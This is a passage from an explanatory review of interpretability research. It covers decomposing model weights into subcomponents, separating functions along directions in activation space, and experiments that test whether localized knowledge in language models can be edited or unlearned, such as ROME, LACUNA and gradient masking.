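The researchers also tried to edit the model by changing what one subcomponent writes, to turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This worked, but a small set of extra weights trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when it trained only a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. These small demonstrations suggest that some subcomponents have fairly specific effects.

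### Grouping the pieces again

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, while a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a clustering step that joins subcomponents into larger components. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce this cost:

cost = Σ *s*ᵢ (log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is the number of times the model needs group *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the group's total rank. The first part of the cost favours fewer groups, the second favours simpler ones, and α sets the balance between them. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging two equally common subcomponents lowers the cost if the model needs the second at least 13% of the times it needs the first. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%.

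This is again a hard partition, with subcomponents as the units, so the query subcomponent that serves two attention behaviours can be in only one group. The algorithm also checks only whether the model needs subcomponents at the same token position, so it may fail to join a query and a key that always work together at different positions. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found single subcomponents easy enough to interpret. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but a claim about a whole capability would need a way to decide which subcomponents belong to it.

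The subcomponents also vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction with the most similar one from another run and found average cosine similarities of 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower, but per-layer transcoders with the usual training reached 0.81. For the subcomponents' complete rank-one matrices, the average was only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, "the component for French" could refer to different weights in different runs on the same model and data.

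### What these methods take for granted

All three methods assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. Some mechanisms can still be used often, as the previous-token subcomponents are active almost everywhere. But in a reply to *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the post announcing the adversarial method, one of the researchers expected trouble if many mechanisms in a layer were active at every position. Two mechanisms that the model always uses together would also be hard to separate, because no input shows what either does alone.

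The methods also equate simplicity with low rank, and other definitions would produce different parts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for units with few connections in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. By that standard, the sum and difference components are more complicated than the components that each hold the weights out of one neuron, because they each have four connections instead of two, although all four components are equally simple by rank. Components also don't have to add up to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs the gradients of individual samples instead.

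Cao and colleagues doubt that the adversarial method's objectives are enough to find meaningful parts in larger models. They applied it to one matrix in each of three models, then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five examples, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another. It picked correctly 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature was no more selective than removing random ones.

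Their own method scored between 57% and 68% on the first test, and its removals were 2.7 to 6.7 times as selective as random ones. It learns a feature dictionary along with the weight components and switches each component on only when its feature is active. But its loss doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to be removable in every combination, so it doesn't guarantee the two properties that distinguish the adversarial method. The researchers were also comparing their own method with the adversarial one, which is sensitive to its settings, so the results show that the adversarial method doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but not that it can't transfer.

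Finally, the methods rely on training data that include the uses that matter, which is a serious limitation for rare capabilities. In the 67-million-parameter model, a subcomponent that had full importance at one position in two million and none elsewhere would have an average importance below the cutoff and count as dead. The weights behind a capability that the data never exercise could also end up in the remainder Δ, which has an importance of zero by definition. The sum includes those weights, so the model would still have the capability, but no live subcomponent would reveal it.

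## How the choice of axes changes what looks separate

Two weight components can use all the same neurons and still work independently, and the same is true of activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons that carry two unrelated quantities, *a* and *b*:

neuron 1 = (*a* + *b*)/√2

neuron 2 = (*a* − *b*)/√2

Later layers recover *a* by adding the two neurons and dividing by √2, and *b* by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and dividing by √2. If we remove neuron 1, they compute (*a* − *b*)/2 instead of *a* and (*b* − *a*)/2 instead of *b*. If we remove neuron 2, they compute (*a* + *b*)/2 for both. Removing either neuron therefore corrupts both quantities, and a researcher who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the layer has no separate parts.

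This is the earlier case of polysemantic neurons without superposition. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees again gives each quantity its own axis. We can then set one quantity's coordinate to zero and rotate back, which removes that quantity without changing the other.

Rotating the axes isn't always enough to separate *a* and *b*. Suppose instead that neuron 1 is *a* + 0.6*b* and neuron 2 is 0.8*b*. Later layers can read *b* from neuron 2 alone, so zeroing neuron 1 destroys *a* and spares *b*. But zeroing neuron 2 leaves them with *a* + 0.6*b* instead of *a*. No rotation can fix this, because the directions for *a* and *b* are only about 53 degrees apart and a rotation keeps its axes at right angles. A linear map that can also stretch and shear the space gives the coordinates neuron 1 − 0.75 × neuron 2, which equals *a*, and 1.25 × neuron 2, which equals *b*.

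### Three nested levels

Saha and colleagues built a test around this idea. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix *Q* and divide the resulting coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a block for everything else. They then vary what *Q* may do:

| Level | What *Q* may do | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | Each function has its own neurons |
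| Orthogonal | Rotate the space | Each function has its own directions, at right angles to the other's |
| Invertible | Also stretch and shear, up to a limit | Each function has its own directions, at any angle |

Each level includes the one above it, so the interesting result is the strictest level at which two functions can be separated. The limit in the last row applies to the map's condition number, which is its largest stretch in any direction divided by its smallest. Without this limit, the map could greatly magnify directions in which the activations barely vary.

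For small recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step, they trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ:

loss = error of *f*ₐ(*z*ₐ) on task A + error of *f*ᵦ(*z*ᵦ) on task B + λ × regulariser

Here *z*ₐ and *z*ᵦ are the two blocks, and the regulariser depends on the level. The loss rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't penalise a block for also containing information about the other task, and it includes no ablations, so ablating the blocks afterwards is a real test. The test isn't completely independent of the training, though, because every 100 rounds the researchers estimated how selective the damage from ablating each block would be, and they kept the version with the best estimate.

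### The double dissociation index

To score the ablations, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(*S*ₐ, *S*ᵦ) − max(*C*ₐ, *C*ᵦ))

The *S* values are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation should harm, and the *C* values are the drops on the task that it should spare. The index is the smaller of the two *S* values minus the larger of the two *C* values, so the hard partition of the four-neuron layer scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

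One of the recurrent networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. These are its accuracies after ablations with the invertible map, averaged over ten training runs:

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the worse side effect is 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. That is better than it sounds, because guessing gives 50% accuracy, which limits the drops to about 37 points. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero for every block size, so only the most flexible level worked. Blocks of 15 dimensions were enough in this 256-neuron network. The last row shows that the network also has machinery that both tasks need.

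Saha and colleagues also looked for the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. The predictions were good (*R*² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Finding information along a direction therefore doesn't show that the network depends on it.

### Tanh and softplus networks

In another experiment, each network learned 11 tasks, and Saha and colleagues tried to separate two that have nothing in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the activation function tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose outputs are always positive.

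| Activation function | DDI by neuron | DDI after rotation | DDI after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The neuron column comes from assigning neurons to tasks by how much their activity varies during each task. A search for a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Yang and others concluded in 2019 that tanh networks lack the specialised groups of neurons found in softplus networks. They were right about the neurons, but the two tasks still depend on largely separate directions.

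The softplus networks scored slightly lower with the linear map than with rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map. So, as with spectral clustering, a low score may just mean that the search missed the best answer.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but they ablated only the recurrent networks and tested these pairs by retrieval. In their discussion, they list behavioural tests as a next step.

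The researchers trained *Q* on pairs of inputs that share one property but not the other. For vision, some pairs showed the same scene in two artistic styles, and others showed two scenes in the same style. For language, they paired a sentence with a paraphrase, and with a sentence that had the same grammar but different words. Training pulled the inputs in each pair together within the block for the property they shared. The researchers then checked which property new inputs shared with their nearest neighbours in each block.

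With a linear map, an image's neighbours in the style block of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with rotation and 1.1 with reordering. For content, the corresponding ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, with no useful separation by neuron and strong separation after a linear map. The main exception was the ResNet family of image classifiers, where even the linear map barely separated style from content.

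These results show that a linear map can sort the information in a layer. Removing the style block could still impair object recognition, as the motion and colour directions illustrate.

They also don't show that the neurons of language models are unspecialised in general. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values on a different version of the problem, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same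 domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

The two studies don't conflict, because Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain and so didn't test the split that Saha and colleagues tested. Han and colleagues also used the neurons inside MLP blocks, while Saha and colleagues mostly used the output of a late layer, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. An overlap of 12.9% means that even similar tasks have mostly different top neurons, so the four domains don't correspond to four cleanly separated groups of neurons.

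### A definition based on shared neurons

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, start from the software engineer's idea of a module, a piece of a program that people can check or reuse separately. They take a classifier and make one component for each class by keeping some of the network's neurons or channels and deleting the rest. To classify an input, they run all the components and choose the class with the highest score. They measure how much two components share by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one:

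overlap = |*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ|

In the four-neuron layer, if quotations use neurons 1 to 3 and French uses neurons 3 and 4, the overlap is ¼.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a network counts as decomposable if no two components overlap by more than 0.5, every component leaves out at least 30% of the units, and the components together disagree with the original network on at most 10% of borderline inputs. Borderline inputs are the 20% on which the original network's top two classes are closest. They focus on these inputs because two classifiers with similar overall accuracy can still treat difficult cases differently.

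| Network and task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 topics | Learned masks over neurons | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 news topics | Learned masks over neurons | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| BERT-small, 14 topics | Pruning of single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

The last row shows why the definition needs an overlap condition. Pruning preserved almost every answer, but the 14 components were nearly identical. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration the researchers tried.

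The overlap condition is lenient. In the successful case, each component kept half of the units, and two randomly chosen halves would overlap by ⅓ on average. An overlap of 0.36 therefore shows that the components aren't copies of each other, but not that they share fewer neurons than expected by chance. The test also measures only whether a component is sufficient on its own, not whether deleting it from the full network would spare the other classes.

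Lee and colleagues define parts as sets of neurons or channels, which may partly overlap, whereas Saha and colleagues define them as sets of directions, and every neuron may contribute to all of these sets. In the example with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, both functions need both neurons, so the overlap is 1 and the layer fails Lee and colleagues' test. By Saha and colleagues' standard, the layer separates perfectly after a rotation. Lee and colleagues say their definition could apply to other kinds of unit, so someone could rotate a layer and then measure the overlap between sets of directions.

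They suggest that vision models have "intrinsic barriers" to decomposition. Their experiments support at most the narrower claim that these models are hard to divide by class into sets of neurons or channels. Dividing them into directions for content and style may still work.

### When training produces specialised neurons

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, offer a theory of why some networks have one variable per neuron and others mix them. They study a simple network that stores variables *s* in neurons *z* and then reads them back:

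*z* = *W*ᵢₙ*s* + *b*ᵢₙ

*s* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ

The theory's main assumptions are that activations can't be negative, that the network recovers the variables perfectly, that it has more neurons than variables, and that it uses the solution with the lowest energy. Energy is the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

Nonnegativity makes the neurons' own axes special. Without it, we could rotate *z* and adjust the weights to compensate, and neither the output nor the energy would change. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) describe nonnegativity as breaking this rotational symmetry. They also extend the theory to inputs in which the variables are already mixed. For these inputs, the angles between the variables' directions also affect whether neurons specialise.

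Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. We can give each its own neuron, *s*₁ + 1 and *s*₂ + 1, where the constant keeps the activation from going negative, or use one mixed neuron, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*. In both cases, the total average squared activation is the sum of the two variables' variances plus the squared constants, so only the constants make a difference. For the separate neurons, they add 1² + 1² = 2.

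If both variables can be −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs *b* = 2, which gives a penalty of 4, so separate neurons have a lower penalty. If extreme values never coincide, so that |*s*₁| + |*s*₂| is never above 1.2, *b* = 1.2 is enough. The penalty is then 1.44, which is lower than with separate neurons.

The neurons specialise exactly when the smallest convex shape containing all the combinations of values in the data encloses a certain ellipse, which depends on the variables' minimum values and correlations. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A simpler sufficient condition is that every combination of extreme values occurs. The variables can then be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons. Near the threshold, deleting a single data point can change the best solution from specialised to mixed.

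Dorrell and colleagues found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks with the same pressures. One network had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it was. Removing corner combinations of these two variables from the data produced mixed neurons, but removing the diagonal did not, even though it also made the variables dependent.

This fits the difference between softplus networks, whose activations can't be negative, and tanh networks, whose activations can. The match is only suggestive, because the theory assumes a linear network and an explicit energy penalty. Factors other than nonnegativity can also make certain axes special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when tanh operated along directions other than the neurons' own, the activations aligned with those directions instead. The special axes therefore come from how designers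 apply the activation function. But aligned activations don't guarantee that each axis serves only one task, as the tanh networks with a neuron-level index of 0.00 show.

The theory also suggests a reason to doubt some reports of mixed neurons. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the third object's neurons vary with the positions of both and would call them mixed. Some apparently polysemantic neurons in language models may likewise specialise in something that nobody has measured.

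The theory assumes there are more neurons than variables, so it leaves out superposition. It therefore can't predict whether a language model will have neurons dedicated to a particular capability.

### Whether a flexible map can separate anything

A nonlinear map with no restrictions on its form can create the separation it is used to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. In such a match, swapping part of the transformed activations between two inputs changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts.

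Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, which was to work out which of two people receives something, yet the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. When the maps were limited to rotations and reflections, the results were close to perfect only for a fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test much more informative, but the test then misses anything that the network stores nonlinearly.

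Linear maps can still overfit, and Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps with the same amounts of stretching | Any map this flexible would work | DDI of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps |
| Maps trained on shuffled motion and colour targets | Training can separate arbitrary targets | DDI of 0.010, against 0.261 |
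| Random content and style labels in Swin-Base | Training can sort images by arbitrary labels | Retrieval ratios near 1, which is chance |
| Pairs of tasks that share a computation | The method separates any two tasks | DDI of at most 0.052 |

In a similar test on images of digits, the method failed to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed. This is the correct result, because the content determines the digit. Together, these controls are good evidence that the separation depends on the network and the task, not just on the freedom of the map. The control with shared computations is especially useful because it uses real tasks and its reported score is the best over all the settings tried, which favors the method.

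One weakness is that some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they can magnify differences too small to matter to the rest of the network. Saha and colleagues found separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching doesn't explain all of it. Given what Sutter and colleagues found, repeating the search on untrained networks would be another useful check.

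An intervention on a learned direction can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce, and none of the controls in the table rules this out. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose that coordinate 1 is 0 on one input and 1 on another but has no influence on the output, while coordinate 2 would influence the output but is always 0. Swapping the whole state between the two inputs doesn't change the output. But if we replace only the first input's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second's, both coordinates rise by ½ and coordinate 2 now changes the output, so the diagonal looks important although the network never uses it.

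The remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, has the opposite effect on coordinate 2, which is why swapping everything has no effect. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping parts at right angles add up to the effect of swapping the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have an opposing effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, a popular way of learning which part to swap typically scored two to three times as high as swapping everything. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained for matching the effect that the network itself produces instead of making the effect as large as possible.

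Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. This problem affects Saha and colleagues less because they train for accurate readouts rather than large effects, although they did favour versions with larger selective drops when choosing which to keep. The comparison would be most useful for their vision and language subspaces, where they have yet to intervene on the models' behaviour.

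## Tests of whether located knowledge can be removed

Researchers can test a claim about where a model stores some knowledge by trying to delete the knowledge there. If the claim is right, changing those weights should remove the knowledge and leave everything else intact, and changing the same number of other weights should work less well. Most such tests come from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose specific knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Researchers give an unlearning method a forget set of what the model should lose and usually a retain set of what it should keep. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

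Removing knowledge is an imperfect test of where a model stores it. Suppose an early layer adds 5 to the score for "Seattle" whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle, and the model can't answer correctly without this. Training a later layer to subtract 5 would stop the answer without changing the layer that holds the fact. Later training that weakens the subtraction could then bring the answer back, so a test that checks only the model's answers can't distinguish erasing the fact from hiding it. Editing the early layer can also fail to stop the answer, either because the editing method is clumsy or because another layer adds a second 5.

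### Causal tracing and editing

In 2022, Meng and others used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. The method takes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 92.3%. The second run adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. A larger recovery in the probability means that those activations carry more information about the fact. On average, the results pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers, so Meng and others designed an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a weight matrix in one of them.

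In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

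That comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. It helped most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise.

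Their explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact through the model, while an edit can override that information from an earlier or later layer. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They judged edits by the model's outputs, so the experiment shows that edits in many places can change an answer. Some of those places could still be better than others for removing the underlying knowledge.

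### Editing the layers where a model looks facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that some parts of a model are better places than others to edit when removing knowledge. Earlier work had suggested that when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, MLPs in certain layers look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name. Later components then extract the sport to produce an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to pick out the extraction stage because it affects the output most directly. Editing that stage leaves the sport in the representation of the name, where other components may still be able to read it.

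To find the lookup stage, they trained linear probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only these MLPs to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They repeated this with the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing and in random components. The results are averages over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

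The edits had used prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer with any reliability, and their accuracy was more than 40 points higher than the others'. Later training also restored less of the original knowledge in these models, about 20% compared with up to 63% in models edited by causal tracing. In the models edited by causal tracing, probes on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly. This result is partly guaranteed, because editing a late layer can't change the activations before it, but it shows that the knowledge was still there.

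The advantage largely disappeared when the task was to turn every basketball player into a golfer. The comparison of later training comes from a single task, because in the others the facts returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. This kind of editing also requires someone to work out the mechanism first. Guo and colleagues could use probes only because there were three sports to choose from. For a more varied set of facts, they had to trace the influence of components backwards from the answer, first to the extraction stage and then to the MLPs that supply it.

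*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) locates weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. It finds that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model is running. Directly ablating the vectors removes the associated knowledge and makes it harder to extract.

### When the right weights work no better than the wrong ones

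*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied Hase and colleagues' question to unlearning and reached an equally discouraging answer. Its units were the outgoing weight vectors of single MLP neurons. The models had to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. The researchers first used three published localization methods to choose the 10% of vectors most relevant to this forget set. In both models tested, a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods' choices. Similarly, fine-tuning random sets of modules had worked about as well as fine-tuning Bhandari and colleagues' communities.

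The published methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors, so the researchers set up a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set, picked a random 10% of its vectors, and then trained only those vectors on the forget set. Whatever the model learned from the forget set was therefore in that region. Finally, they applied each of four unlearning algorithms twice, once to the true region and once to an equally large region elsewhere. The algorithms make the forgotten answers less likely (WGA), treat them as examples to avoid (NPO and DPO) or scramble the model's internal representations of them (RMU). These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over five runs, where a higher score means a better balance between forgetting and retention:

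| Algorithm | True region | Other region |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 |

None of the 16 comparisons, across two models and two measures, came close to statistical significance (every *p*-value was above 0.3). The researchers also trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the other region did about as well as the true one.

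This is strong evidence that changes in many different places can stop a model from giving an answer, but much weaker evidence that all those places are equally good for erasing knowledge. While an algorithm changed the other region, the vectors trained on the facts stayed frozen, so it can't have erased anything from them. Its changes must have cancelled the vectors' effect, like the later layer that subtracts 5.

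### LACUNA, a test with a known answer

Researchers can't test whether an unlearning method changes the right weights unless they know which weights those are. Using an attribution method to find them would be circular, because agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing the weights before the model sees the data.

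The researchers started with two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 fictional people, each with personal details such as an email address and a phone number. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. (The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks were not eligible.) They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. For each training example, a gradient determines how much every weight changes. If an example concerned someone in one group, the researchers set the gradient to zero for all weights outside that group's share, so the example could change only that share. This is called gradient masking. Ordinary text could still change every weight.

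When the personal data could change only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the details to a useful degree. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than when the data could change all the weights. The researchers kept only details that a model could recite, and used three of the groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set. Each set had 100 people for each of four details: email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number.

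Localization is scored by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that an unlearning method changed a random weight from the forget groups' shares more than a random weight from elsewhere. Suppose the method changed two weights inside those shares by 5 and 1, and two weights outside them by 3 and 0. The inside weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignores location scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Each method's score is the highest it gets across several measures of change, such as the size of the change or how far it reverses what the weight had learned.

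Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, rewrites matrices in a few early and middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers by changing weights anywhere. For comparison, the researchers added OracleGrad, which they told the true location. It makes the forgotten answers less likely and the retained ones more likely, but can change only weights in the forget groups' shares. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

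| Method | Localization (AUC) | Answer still correct, forget set | Answer still correct, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The last two columns show the share of answer tokens that the model still gets right. Localization was almost the same for the other details and for the larger model, at 0.500 to 0.516 for the ordinary methods and 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad. SimNPO therefore removed most of the email addresses while hardly distinguishing the weights that held them from the rest.

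OracleGrad's high AUC is unsurprising, because it could only change weights in the true location. Its success at removing the data is more interesting, because its training objective is very simple. It also did little damage to general knowledge in the larger model, lowering MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered them by 25 to 31 points.

Later training brought back the fewest email addresses after OracleGrad and many more after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise removal really erases the data. The results for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers don't fit this pattern. For these, SimNPO resisted later training as well as OracleGrad did, although its AUC was no better than for email addresses. The larger model also leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. The people whose details came back after SimNPO were often the same ones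 as after OracleGrad, so some data may be hard to remove by any method.

LACUNA is an especially hard test for methods that choose whole layers or modules, because its random layout spreads each group's weights evenly over all the eligible matrices. No layer holds noticeably more of a group's weights than another, so these methods have no basis for choosing one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers instead assigned whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorised the data about as well as before. A version of LACUNA built that way would test whether existing methods can find these larger units.

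The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it can change, and the comparison doesn't include a version of it restricted to an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran that control but judged it by the model's outputs. The two studies are compatible if choosing the right location matters little for stopping a model from giving an answer but matters a lot for keeping the answer from coming back. Checking this would require running both tests in the same experiment.

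### Finding the right layers

Larger targets, such as whole layers, may be easier to find than scattered weights. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for such layers in models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on fictional people's faces and life stories, then tried to make the models forget some of those people.

Before trying to remove any information, researchers transplanted weights to test where one model had stored it. Copying only the fine-tuned MLP weights into the original model restored about 80% of the effect of copying both the MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. This is better evidence about storage than causal tracing because it moves weights rather than activations. The two figures total more than 100%, which suggests that some of the information is in both places.

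Ko and colleagues then used causal tracing to rank the MLP layers and applied NPO to only the top quarter. They compared this with equally large sets of other MLP layers and with attention layers:

| Layers changed in Qwen2.5-VL | Correct answers, forget set | Correct answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 83% |
| MLPs ranked highest | 50% | 77% |
| MLPs ranked in the middle | 66% | 72% |
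| MLPs ranked lowest | 16% | 17% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers near the tracing peak | 74% | 77% |

Only the highest-ranked MLPs gave both substantial forgetting and good retention. When the researchers also trained the model to keep answering questions about visible features such as hair colour, accuracy on the forget set fell to 36%, and accuracy on the retain set fell only a little further.

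These results don't directly contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing could pick the best layer for each fact, because Ko and colleagues used one set of layers for everybody. Ko and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Changing the random layers wrecked the model, perhaps because they included layers that it needs for everything, so they are a poor control. The middle-ranked layers are a more useful comparison. Changing them made the model forget less of the target knowledge and lose more of the retain set.

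In another of the models, causal tracing showed that information about a person came mostly from MLP layers 0 to 5 when the question gave the person's name, and from layers 7 to 12 when the question included a photo. Removing a model's ability to identify someone in a photo may therefore leave it able to answer questions that name that person.

### Reserving weights during training

Gradient masking can also make knowledge easier to remove in the first place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for a subject that they plan to remove. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. What happens to each article depends on its label:

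| Article | Reserved part while the model runs | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

During training, the researchers switch off the reserved weights for some of the other articles, which teaches the rest of the model to work without them. After training, they set these weights to zero. They choose this hard partition of neurons and heads in advance, so no algorithm has to find it afterwards. An earlier technique, gradient routing, disrupted training more because it also blocked learning signals from passing back through some activations. On Wikipedia, a model trained with gradient routing performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data had after 20% of its training.

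An alternative to masking is to filter biology articles out of the training data, but this depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it would have removed over 8% of the training data. Masking works better when labels miss some text, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too, even without a mask.

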